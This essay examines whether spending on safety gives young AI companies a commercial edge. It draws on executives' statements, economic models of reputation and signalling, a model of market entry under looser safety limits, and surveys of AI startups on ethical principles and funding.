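# Does spending on safety win customers for young AI companies?

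## The claim, its four steps and the cost of safety to a young company

An AI startup is a young private company whose product depends on artificial intelligence. Most AI startups lose money in their first years and live on investors' money, so they have to raise more or turn a profit before it runs out. They also have to decide how much to do about the harm their products might cause. For example, a startup could test a chatbot for dangerous answers before release, hire someone to protect customers' data, or turn away a buyer who might misuse the product. Safety investment is the general name for these measures, whether a company spends money or staff time on them or gives up sales.

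Some founders and investors hold that investing in safety pays for itself. They argue that a startup which takes safety seriously from the beginning earns customers' trust, meaning that customers are willing to rely on its product even though they cannot fully check its safety. In their view, this trust gives the startup a lasting edge over its rivals, including incumbents, which already have customers and a reputation in the market. Sceptics think the company would benefit more from putting the same money and time into the product.

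### Who makes the claim

Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a prominent advocate of the claim. In December 2025 she told WIRED that no customer asks for a less safe product. She expanded on this at Stanford's business school, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk averse, and that none of them wishes Claude would "hallucinate" (make things up) more often. Until recently, she said, safety and sales were completely aligned. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability."

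This argument depends heavily on reliability. A model that invents fewer facts and follows instructions is a better product, and a bank would pay for it even if it didn't care about safety. A filter that stops the same model from explaining how to make a bioweapon mostly protects people who will never be customers of the bank or of Anthropic. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call such harms negative externalities. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing them, because the harm falls on other people. So even if no customer wants a less safe product, few may be willing to pay for the parts of safety that protect strangers. No customer wants a slower or more expensive product either, so what matters is which of safety, speed and price a buyer gives up when they conflict.

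The investor Geoff Ralston was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022 and now runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which backs startups that build safety tools. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that safety produces trust and that progress depends on trust. By analogy, he says that passengers board planes without worrying because decades of work made flying safe, and that companies can do business online because a $300 billion security industry lets users and partners rely on their systems.

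Both analogies fit a whole industry better than a single firm. Passengers trust flying in general, and airlines stopped advertising their safety. According to Fortune (2026), they found that using the word "safe" hurt them more than saying nothing, and the aviation security expert Glen Winn says they dropped it for good after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Cybersecurity has a similar limit, because a company that needs it to do business at all gains no advantage over rivals that also have it.

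The idea had organised backing before either statement. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit group of technology investors and executives, published voluntary commitments based on the principle that startups should build in responsible AI practices from the outset. Government Technology reported that 35 companies and investor groups had signed. Some venture capitalists expected such protocols to help them fund more successful startups, according to Axios (2023). The investor Marc Andreessen replied "Absolutely not," according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023).

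Most of these advocates have something to sell. Anthropic sells models to cautious companies, and Ralston's fund has money in startups that sell safety. Inside companies, staff who want a budget for responsible AI often appeal to customer trust and reputation to win over their managers, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft. These motives don't make the claim false, but they make its popularity weak evidence for it.

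### Four steps

For safety investment to give a startup an edge, four things have to be true:

1. The spending makes the product safer.
2. Buyers can tell.
3. Buyers act on it, by choosing the product, paying more for it or staying with it longer.
4. The gain arrives before the startup's cash runs out, and rivals cannot cheaply match it.

The claim is true only if all four steps are true. If each step had an independent 70% chance of being true, the claim would have about a one in four chance.

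Spending on safety may not make products safer, though people tend to assume it does. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even staff responsible for safety work often lacked the expertise to do it well. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. Elsewhere, tight deadlines led to superficial tests.

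Whether buyers can tell which AI products are safer looks like a harder problem. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate directly, and add that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously difficult to explain. Buyers who cannot judge the risk cannot knowingly pay more for a safer product. A careless company can also make the same safety claims as a careful one. Deng and colleagues describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Advertising safety without practising it is usually called safety-washing.

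Buyers who can tell how safe a product is may still care more about something else. Kahn reports that Claude has been winning corporate customers largely because it performs better at tasks such as coding, although the article's headline credits safety with helping Anthropic win over big business. But some buyers do ask for safety features, at least ones they can use themselves. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues review, work on explaining models' decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly asked for it.

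Safety work also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, for instance by delaying a release for further testing. Daniela Amodei partly conceded this at Stanford, where she said that the tension between safety and revenue is now about time. Anthropic had held back a new class of model until software makers could patch the weaknesses it might expose, and customers wanted it anyway. Her brother said in a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that commercial pressure is already intense, and that Anthropic makes it harder for itself "because we have all this safety stuff we do."

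How much a delay hurts a company depends on how much it would gain by being first. Askell and colleagues note that a first mover can patent its inventions, make it hard for customers to switch, and take scarce data and talent before others arrive. But a later entrant can borrow from the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer, and some scholars they cite think late entry is more often the better position. Askell and colleagues say their paper analyzes the pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

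The remaining doubt is that rivals can copy a safety policy. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described how rivals followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months. The policy ties safeguards to the danger a model poses. Such imitation is a success for anyone who wants the whole industry to be safer, but it makes the policy much less useful as a competitive advantage, since rivals may have the same policy before the startup that paid to go first reaches its next funding round.

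### What a startup can buy, and what it gives up

Some safety investment takes money, some takes time, and some means turning money down.

| Safety investment | What it involves | What it displaces |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trying to provoke harmful or biased answers before release; outside audits | Engineers' weeks, and often the release date |
| Filters | Software that blocks dangerous requests and answers | Computing costs on every request, and some harmless uses |
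| Monitoring | Watching for misuse after release and investigating suspicious accounts | Staff time for as long as the product is on sale |
| Security | Protecting customers' data and the company's own systems from attack | Engineers who could be building features |
| Research | Studying why models misbehave and how to prevent it | Scarce specialists, perhaps with nothing to sell for months |
| Refused or delayed sales | Turning away risky customers, dropping a risky product, releasing late | Revenue, and perhaps the chance to be first |

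Anthropic does all of these. Kahn reports that it screens dangerous material out of its training data, runs separate AI models that check prompts and answers, employs red-teamers to attack its own systems, and has a group that investigates suspicious users. It has also refused business, holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control, according to Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

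But Anthropic had about 2,300 employees when Kahn wrote, and a company of ten cannot work through the same list. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, separates practices that one person can take up alone from those that need collective effort and resources. Audits, bias testing and red teaming are all in the second group. Deng and colleagues find that startups have more trouble supporting such work than large technology companies do, because they are under pressure to survive and have no dedicated teams. Refusing a sale needs no team, but it may be the most expensive item in the table for a startup with three customers.

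### Developers, application startups and sellers of safety tools

A model developer trains its own large AI models and can change their behavior directly. An application startup builds a product on a model that someone else trained. It can test, filter and monitor, but its product still depends on the developer's safety work. Most public statements about safety and sales come from developers, so they may not apply to the many young companies that build applications.

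*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which several competing firms use one developer's model. In its example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers when its chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that the costs of such accidents fall on the agencies and never directly on the developer. Competition then generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it collects do not cover the full value of its safety work.

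This is a theory about everyday errors, not catastrophes. If it is roughly right, application startups have the stronger reason to invest in safety, but only because it saves them the cost of accidents. Customers in the model never pay extra for a safer product.

Companies that sell safety tools are a separate case. Ralston's fund backs several, starting with $100,000 each, according to McKay in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Lucid Computing offers cryptographic proof of where an AI computation runs, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against cyberattacks.

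Supporters of such startups argue that sales are a good test of whether anyone needs the tool, and that venture capital can pay for far more work than charity can. Critics reply that a company that needs revenue drifts towards whatever sells, which may be more powerful AI or only the appearance of safety. Some also worry that better tools would let developers build AI faster at the same level of risk. Ralston himself accepts that the pursuit of profit is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as powerful systems that act against human intentions.

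Demand for safety tools does not prove that spending on safety wins customers. A business that buys a filter for its chatbot wants to avoid problems such as an accident, a fine or an insurer's refusal to cover it. It may also be responding to demand from its own customers, which would be evidence for the claim, but the sale alone cannot show this.

### How much revenue would repay one safety engineer

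The figures in this example are invented. A startup has $3 million in cash and spends about $167,000 a month more than it takes in. Its runway, the time it can operate before the cash runs out, is 18 months. It then hires a safety engineer for $250,000 a year, all costs included, or about $21,000 a month. This raises the monthly shortfall to $187,500 and cuts the runway to 16 months, leaving the startup a ninth less time to show investors something worth funding.

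If serving customers cost nothing, the engineer would need to bring in $250,000 a year, say ten new customers at $25,000 each. If the startup keeps 70 cents of each dollar after the cost of running its AI product, it needs about $357,000, or 15 customers. These have to be customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all.

Trust also takes time to build, so suppose that no extra sales arrive for the first nine months. To get its 18 months of runway back, the startup then has to recover 18 months of salary, $375,000, in the remaining nine months. That takes about $60,000 a month in new revenue, or 29 customers, all paying from the start of the tenth month.

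Delaying a release can cost more than the engineer's salary. If the whole company has to wait for the release, each extra month of testing uses up $167,000, eight times the engineer's monthly cost. A four-month pause, as long as Anthropic's with Mythos, would use up more than a fifth of the startup's cash.

The engineer's salary is easier to justify if the work prevents a loss. A company that sells to a few large, cautious buyers could plausibly cover the salary by keeping one client worth $360,000 a year from leaving. An app that charges $20 a month would need about 1,500 subscribers to join or stay because of safety.

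## Economic models of reputation, signalling and market entry

To earn back a safety engineer's salary, a startup needs buyers who will pay for something they cannot see. Economists have studied that problem since 1970, mostly with used cars, job applicants and household goods in mind. Their models show the conditions under which a seller gets paid for hidden quality, though they don't measure how AI customers behave. A young company meets some of those conditions less easily than an established one.

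### Quality that buyers cannot see

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

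AI products could suffer from a milder form of this. If buyers judge every chatbot by the average chatbot, a startup that spends $250,000 on safety raises the average very slightly and shares the benefit with all its rivals. The startup has higher costs than a careless company but cannot charge more.

The comparison with Akerlof's sellers isn't exact, because they know what they are selling, while AI companies may not know how safe their products are. Askell and colleagues point out that a company with inaccurate information about safety will invest less in it than its customers want.

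People still buy used cars, and Akerlof lists some institutions that make this possible. Licences keep out the least competent sellers. Guarantees move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere, which gives the brand's owner a reason to keep quality up. A new company has no brand to lose, so it needs another way to convince buyers.

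### Signals that a careless company would not buy

One way to signal quality is to do something expensive in public. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed when this works. In his example, an employer cannot tell productive applicants, who are worth 2, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the productive ones only 0.5.

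Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A less productive applicant who studies would keep only 0.5, so they don't study. The employer's belief that educated applicants are productive is therefore correct, and the arrangement lasts.

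Spending on safety can signal quality only if it costs careful companies less than careless ones. A safety policy on a website costs both the same, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart, and some survey evidence suggests that investors discount it. An outside audit looks more promising because a company with a sound product pays only the auditor's fee, while a careless one must also pay to fix what the auditor finds.

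Even a signal that works can leave good sellers worse off. If half of Spence's applicants are productive and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. If employers expect education, productive applicants keep only 1.25 after paying for it. Similarly, careful AI companies might prefer a market without audits to one where they all have to pay for them.

Another problem for startups is that a safety signal may reveal how much money a company has instead of how careful it is. A six-month audit might be a minor expense for a careless incumbent but take up a third of a startup's 18-month runway, so buyers who insist on the audit would find the richest companies.

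Some buyers can judge a product's safety for themselves. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's signalling model to employers who differ in how well they can assess applicants directly. Some productive workers skip the costly signal and take jobs with the better-informed employers. By analogy, a careful startup could skip a safety audit and sell first to a bank or hospital that can test the product. However, the better-informed employers in the model make a profit, which suggests that the startup would have to share some of the value of its safety work with those first customers.

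### Reputation and the price of staying safe

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that repeat business at a high enough price keeps a seller honest when no court can enforce its promises. A seller whose price barely covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so it does better to cut quality, keep the savings and close, even if every customer hears about the cheating immediately. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler call "protection money" and which the seller would lose by cheating. Buyers who understand this will distrust a seller who charges less.

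Shapiro (1983) derives a similar premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. A simple version of the argument shows how much a startup would have to do to earn it.

A company sells a service at price p. The service costs H to provide safely and L to provide unsafely. If the company provides it unsafely, customers find out with probability q in each period, and the business then closes. A dollar in the next period is worth d dollars today, where d is less than 1 because people prefer money sooner and the company may not survive to collect it.

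A company that stays safe earns p − H in every period, which is worth (p − H)/(1 − d) in total. A company that cuts corners earns the larger amount p − L, but only until its customers find out, and that is worth (p − L)/(1 − d(1 − q)). Staying safe pays if

(p − H)/(1 − d) ≥ (p − L)/(1 − d(1 − q))

which is the same as

p ≥ H + (H − L)(1 − d)/(dq).

The terms after the first H are the premium. Suppose the safe service costs $6 to provide and the unsafe one $4, and customers have an even chance in each period of finding out that a service is unsafe. An established company with d = 0.9 then needs a price of at least $6.44, while a startup with d = 0.5 needs at least $10. At an interest rate of 5%, d = 0.9 corresponds to a chance of closing of about 5% each period, and d = 0.5 to a chance of nearly one in two.

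The startup cannot charge $10 when an incumbent offers the same safety for $6.44. If it matches the incumbent's price, staying safe is worth $0.89 to it and cutting corners is worth $3.26, so buyers who work this out won't trust it. Klein and Leffler's assumption that managers place no value on honesty is harsh, and the startup's founders may be sincere, but buyers cannot see whether they are.

Disclosure changes the result a great deal. The table gives the lowest price at which staying safe pays.

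| Chance per period that customers find out | Established company (d = 0.9) | Startup (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.22 | $26.00 |
| 25% | $6.89 | $14.00 |
| 50% | $6.44 | $10.00 |
| 100% | $6.22 | $8.00 |

Outside testing or public incident reports would raise the chance that customers find out, and startups have the most to gain from them. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% lowers the price the startup needs by $16 and the price the incumbent needs by $1.78. Even if customers always find out, the startup still needs a higher price than the incumbent.

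This mechanism works poorly for safety. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives safety features as an example of something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product. It also covers the case where buyers discover quality late. If customers always find out, but only three periods after the sale, Shapiro's formula implies that the incumbent needs $6.74 and the startup needs $20. A company that will probably close before the harm appears has little reason to prevent it.

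#### Growth, closing dates and legal minimums

Fast growth can offset a startup's poor chances of survival. Klein and Leffler note that a growing company needs a smaller premium, because cheating its few current customers would lose it many future ones. If the startup's sales grow by 80% in every period it survives, the price it needs falls from $10 to $6.44, the same as the incumbent's. This is a limiting case, since no company grows that fast forever, but growth is probably the best argument in the theory for a startup with venture capital.

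Growth also makes cheating more tempting if a company can expand faster with an unsafe product than with a safe one. Klein and Leffler find that a high enough premium keeps sellers honest as long as cheating doesn't let them expand too much. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra output must be less than 20 times what an honest seller would produce. If we replace the interest rate with the startup's d of 0.5, the limit falls to twice the honest seller's output. That would be a large expansion for a factory, but perhaps not for a software company that rents its computers.

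The premium is even less likely to work for a startup that is visibly running out of money. If everyone knows when a company will close, no premium is large enough to keep it from cutting corners. It will cut them in its last period, when it has no future sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for safety in that period. The company then has no future premium to lose by cutting corners in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Klein and Leffler add that the premium can still work if buyers know only that the company will close someday. A startup with four months of cash and no willing investor is close to having a known closing date.

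A legal minimum standard helps the careful startup because it limits how much a company can save by skimping on safety. If the law raises the cost of the least safe permitted service from $4 to $5, the startup needs to charge $8 instead of $10, and the incumbent $6.22 instead of $6.44. This halves the startup's disadvantage. Buyers who were happy with the cheaper service are worse off, because they can no longer buy it.

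#### Why a premium may not be an advantage

A company that can charge the premium isn't necessarily better off. In Shapiro's model nobody believes a newcomer's promises, so it has to sell its safe service at first for the price of an unsafe one. In the example, it charges $4 for a service that costs $6 to provide, losing $2 on each customer in the first period. If d is 0.9 and customers always find out the quality after one period, it then earns a premium of about 22 cents per customer in each later period. The present value of those premiums is exactly $2, so they only make up for the initial loss.

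Repayment is also slow, taking nine periods to recover the $2 even without interest. If a period is three months, that is 27 months, nine months longer than an 18-month runway. A reputation doesn't keep rivals out either, since they can build their own by accepting the same early losses. Shapiro says this might change if the first company to build a reputation had an advantage over later ones, but the model doesn't include such an advantage. So the model supports the view that customers pay for trust, but not the view that trust provides a lasting advantage.

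Companies in Klein and Leffler's model also end up with no excess profit. The price premium attracts rivals, who cannot undercut it because buyers distrust low prices. They compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless if the company lost its good name, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending shows buyers that the company has a lot to lose. According to *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, a reply to their paper, such displays are useful only if companies' costs differ and buyers cannot tell which companies have which costs.

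In theory, an AI startup could reassure buyers with a costly advertising campaign instead of spending on safety. Safety research is useful in itself, but it may reassure buyers less, because the researchers can take much of its value to another employer, so the startup has less to lose by letting buyers down.

Large companies can also benefit from the reputation of their existing products. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) shows that a company with a monopoly on one product may be able to put the same brand on a new product and convince customers of its quality at a lower price than existing competitors can. A software company that dominates one market and adds an AI assistant could have this advantage over a startup with a single product.

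### A model in which lower standards help the newcomer

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market in which being unknown helps a newcomer, whereas in the reputation models it hurts. The incumbent must meet strict safety demands or its reputation suffers, but the newcomer faces less scrutiny and can therefore offer a less safe product.

Both companies in the model train an AI system on examples. Every question has an answer that performs best and an answer that is safest, and the two usually differ. Each company labels some of its examples with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest ones, then fits a statistical model (a ridge regression) to the mixture. More safe labels make the system safer but reduce its performance. Each company chooses the mixture that performs best within its own limit on safety violations, and the newcomer's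 limit is looser. All customers choose the system that performs best.

Jagadeesan and colleagues then calculate the entry threshold, the smallest number of examples with which the newcomer can match the incumbent's performance. They first show that the threshold stays finite even if the incumbent has unlimited data. More data lets the incumbent balance performance and safety more exactly, but it still has to give up some performance for safety. A newcomer with no safety limit only needs enough data to make the performance it loses through errors smaller than the performance the incumbent gives up.

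A rough calculation from their formulas suggests that if public pressure raises the share of examples for which an incumbent uses safe labels from 10% to 20%, a newcomer can match the incumbent's performance with about one sixtieth of the data it needed before. For an incumbent with unlimited data, the performance loss is proportional to the square of that share, so it quadruples. The newcomer's errors shrink slowly with data, in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.34, an exponent that other researchers estimated from real language models.

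The result depends on a conflict between safety and performance. The more closely the two align, the more data the newcomer needs. If Daniela Amodei is right that safety and sales are mostly aligned, a startup has less to gain from being lax about safety.

The amount of data a newcomer needs also depends on the size of the incumbent's dataset. When that dataset is small, both companies are limited mainly by a lack of data, and the newcomer needs about as much as the incumbent. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows roughly as the incumbent's data raised to the power 0.75, so if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 8 times as much. Beyond that range, the exponent drops to 0, and further data for the incumbent barely raises the requirement. A looser safety limit therefore helps a newcomer most against incumbents with the most data.

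The advantage shrinks if the newcomer has to be nearly as safe as the incumbent. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the gap between the performance each company could reach with unlimited data. Halving this gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is smaller. The data needed grows without limit as the two companies' safety standards converge. A startup that voluntarily adopted the incumbent's standard would give up its whole advantage.

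#### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's bleak result for careful startups follows largely from its assumption that customers choose on performance alone. It therefore shows what happens if customers don't reward safer products, but it cannot test whether real customers would reward them.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume a looser limit for newcomers. They argue that recent rules and bills place the heaviest requirements on models trained with the most computing power, and that the public is more likely to discover failures in a product with many users. The second reason sounds right for a consumer chatbot, but it would not apply to a business customer that asks every supplier the same safety questions. It would take evidence to show whether startups face less scrutiny.

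A newcomer's success might also remove its advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues study only whether a newcomer can enter the market, and leave open whether it survives. A lax startup that wins millions of users will attract the scrutiny its rival faced before, and may have a less safe product and fewer staff to fix it.

Some kinds of safety don't fit the model either. If one system can serve every group of users equally well, a fairness requirement does not hurt an incumbent with unlimited data, and the incumbent keeps all its customers. The model also leaves out application startups. Tsoy's model includes such companies but assumes they are all alike, so it cannot show whether a startup gains on an incumbent.

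Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that letting new companies enter the market with lax safety standards leads to a race to the bottom, and that regulators who scrutinise only the dominant companies may get more competition but less safety.

### Companies with little to lose

Lawsuits can make safety profitable even when customers don't notice it, but a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Under limited liability, its owners lose their investment if it fails but don't have to cover the remaining damages.

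Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, and that a safety engineer who costs $250,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the engineer is worth hiring from society's point of view. A company with $100 million in assets would hire the engineer, because it would have to pay the damages in full. A startup with $3 million in cash can lose only that $3 million, which is an expected loss of $30,000 a year. It saves money by not hiring the engineer and going bankrupt if the harm occurs.

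The owners would also lose the company's future profits, and this may change their decision. If they value the business at more than $25 million, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss greater than the cost of the engineer. A startup with good prospects could therefore be as careful as a much larger company, while one whose funding round has just collapsed has a strong incentive to take the risk. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating company cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Founders who can do so have less to lose.

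Having few assets also makes a startup's promises less valuable. It could offer to compensate customers for any harm, as used-car sellers do with a guarantee, but a $50 million guarantee from a company with $3 million is worth at most $3 million. The size of the legal risk is also unclear. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was still uncertain who should be liable when autonomous systems harm the public.

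### Harm to people who are not customers

Safety that protects strangers is harder to sell than safety that protects the buyer, but how much harder depends on the product. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers want working brakes for their own sake, so the market also gives pedestrians some protection.

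Facial recognition is a harder case because the customer may cause the harm, for instance by using it to suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues argue that safeguards may not be worth their cost to a company that is not liable for such misuse. They say this is why Microsoft called for regulation requiring all companies to invest in safeguards.

In the worked example, a service costs $6 to provide if it protects strangers and $4 if it doesn't. Customers who care only about themselves would pay $4 for either, so the careful company would lose $2 on every sale. Disclosure wouldn't help, because customers who learned that strangers were unprotected would have no reason to leave. A company could still lose sales by harming strangers if its customers feared bad publicity or legal trouble of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incentives are also weak when harm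 is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

Many founders would protect strangers even if doing so won them no customers. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit because this is the worst case for safety. They don't find the assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true. Employees and investors often care about the effects of their company's products, and these motives mostly lead to more safety. But when a founder spends on safety out of conscience, the spending isn't evidence that safety wins customers.

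### Which startups have the best case

Askell and colleagues describe the conditions under which market forces reward safety. Companies and customers must both have accurate information about how safe the product is, though customers can get it by seeing the harm after release. Customers must also prefer the safer product and act on that preference. Finally, companies must value their long-term dealings with the same customers and regulators.

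A startup that sells software for writing up medical notes could meet most of these conditions. Mistakes hurt the hospital that buys the software and may come to light within weeks. The hospital can run its own tests before signing and decide later whether to renew. A startup whose image generator lets users make fake pictures of other people fits the conditions much less well. The victims aren't customers and may never learn which product made the picture. Some users may choose the generator because it has no filter.

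The medical startup is still at a disadvantage against an incumbent that hospitals expect to be around in ten years. More money would reduce that disadvantage. In the worked example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the price the startup needs from $10 to $7.71, a slightly larger reduction than perfect disclosure would achieve. So a careful startup might gain more credibility by extending its runway than by publishing its test results, and paying a safety engineer shortens the runway.

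## Surveys of AI startups and their investors

Most early-stage startups have to win over investors before they have many customers, so safety work could pay for itself by helping them raise money, even if no customer noticed it. Surveys of founders and investors have mostly covered "ethical" or "responsible" AI, which includes fairness and privacy, so their results are only indirect evidence about spending on safety.

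### What startups reported in 2021

The main numbers on young AI companies come from Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*. From January to March 2021 they contacted 3,790 AI startups around the world, found mainly through the business database Crunchbase. Founders and other executives sent 225 replies, a response rate of 6%. The startups that replied were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, though almost half had ten or fewer.

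Bessen and colleagues give detailed results for 160 of these firms, of which 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of their principles, 23% of the 160 had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some of their training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. These questions applied only to firms with principles, and among those the shares are about 40%, 35% and 11%.

Many startups therefore gave something up for their principles, but it's unclear how much. A firm that once declined a small contract would give the same answer as one that gave up its biggest client. Bessen and colleagues also warn that some of these events might have happened anyway. An earlier summary, *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021), gives 30% for dismissals and 9% for refused business. The labels look swapped, since the tables in the 2022 paper count 37 firms that refused business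 and 10 that dismissed someone.

The ethics questions were mainly about bias. They covered unconscious bias training, expert advice on ethics, the hiring of women and minorities as programmers, and racial and gender diversity in training data. None covered testing a product for dangerous answers or preventing misuse. The questions closest to safety were about data protection. Firms with principles were more likely to encrypt data and to record who had looked at it.

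### Which startups adopt principles

Startups that worked with other technology companies to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. Startups that had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, were 24 points more likely to have them.

The link with data sharing is the survey's closest evidence on customer trust. A large company that hands data to a careless startup could get into trouble itself, so it may prefer partners with ethical principles. But Bessen and colleagues make no causal claim, and they suggest the influence could also run the other way, with large companies teaching their partners about ethics through accelerators and marketing programmes.

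The partners may not have been large, either. The survey asked only whether a startup collaborated with "other technology firms" to access data, which would include other startups. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on a later, larger sample, in which 48% of startups had a data-sharing relationship but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Startups that shared data were also 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business over their principles. Part of this gap arises because they were more likely to have principles, again by 23 points. If 40% of firms with principles turn down business, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 9 points.

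#### Correcting for who replied

The survey had a 6% response rate, so the startups that replied may differ from those that didn't. To correct for this, Bessen and colleagues use a method devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimate each startup's chance of replying from its age and location, using records of about 4,300 firms. From this chance they calculate the inverse Mills ratio, which is higher for firms that were unlikely to reply, and include it in the regression that predicts whether a firm has principles. If the kinds of firm that rarely reply also tend to lack principles, including the ratio should account for the difference.

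The correction is most reliable when age and location affect whether a firm replies but have no direct effect on whether it has principles. Age probably does have a direct effect, since about 75% of the firms without principles were less than three years old, compared with 56% of the firms with them.

Bessen and colleagues also use coarsened exact matching, which sorts firms into groups of similar age, size and country and weights them so that firms with and without principles have the same mix. In both weighted sets, 56% of firms are young, 41% have their headquarters in the United States and 28% are small. The method cannot balance traits it leaves out, such as the industry a startup sells to. More than 40% of the firms with principles sold to financial companies or to healthcare, where customers may insist on both principles and careful handling of data.

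Neither method changes the gaps much, since a simple comparison without them also gives 23 and 24 points. Even the full models explain only about 3% of the variation in which startups have principles, so they leave out most of the reasons.

#### A contradiction about investors

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, startups that had raised money from institutional investors after the seed stage were more likely to have principles, but in the paper's main funding table they were 25 points less likely.

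Another table may explain the abstract. It has separate terms for funding before the end of 2019 and for institutional funding, plus an interaction term for startups with both. Startups with only the earlier funding were 47 percentage points less likely to have principles than startups with no recorded funding. Startups with both were 16 points less likely (the sum of the coefficients −0.47, −0.06 and +0.37). So among startups with the earlier funding, those that also had institutional funding were more likely to have principles.

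This is weak support for the abstract. The paper's summary table shows that only 11% of the firms, about 18, had institutional funding. The interaction term is so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to 74 points. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), published in July 2022, no longer mentions institutional funding.

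Even if the numbers agreed, the comparison would be weak evidence about whether ethics attracts investors. The startups raised their funding before the survey, so the tables can show whether startups with money adopt principles. It would be more relevant to the claim to know whether startups with principles later raise money.

### Policies, actions and later funding

The researchers took up that question in a later paper, *The Role of Ethical Principles in AI Startups*. They surveyed 4,593 startups, received 376 replies, and matched the answers with funding records from Crunchbase and PitchBook and with employees' LinkedIn profiles. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of the paper, reports that having an ethics policy was not correlated with funding. About 40% of the startups with a policy had never given anything up to enforce it.

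The "pro-ethics actions" that the paper counts were associated with funding. Impink's slides list four of these actions. The startups' answers changed little from the first wave to the larger sample.

| | First wave (160 startups) | Larger sample (376 startups) |
|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 58% | 59% |
| Hired a minority or female programmer | 69% | 62% |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% | 45% |
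| Sought expert advice on ethics | 35% | 36% |
| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% | 24% |

Startups that had taken one action had raised little more than those that had taken none. The link between actions and funding grew stronger with the number of actions, and was significant for startups that had taken three or more. It also appeared stronger among startups that used neural networks and other complex systems. Startups that had a policy and had discarded data because of it also did better at raising money.

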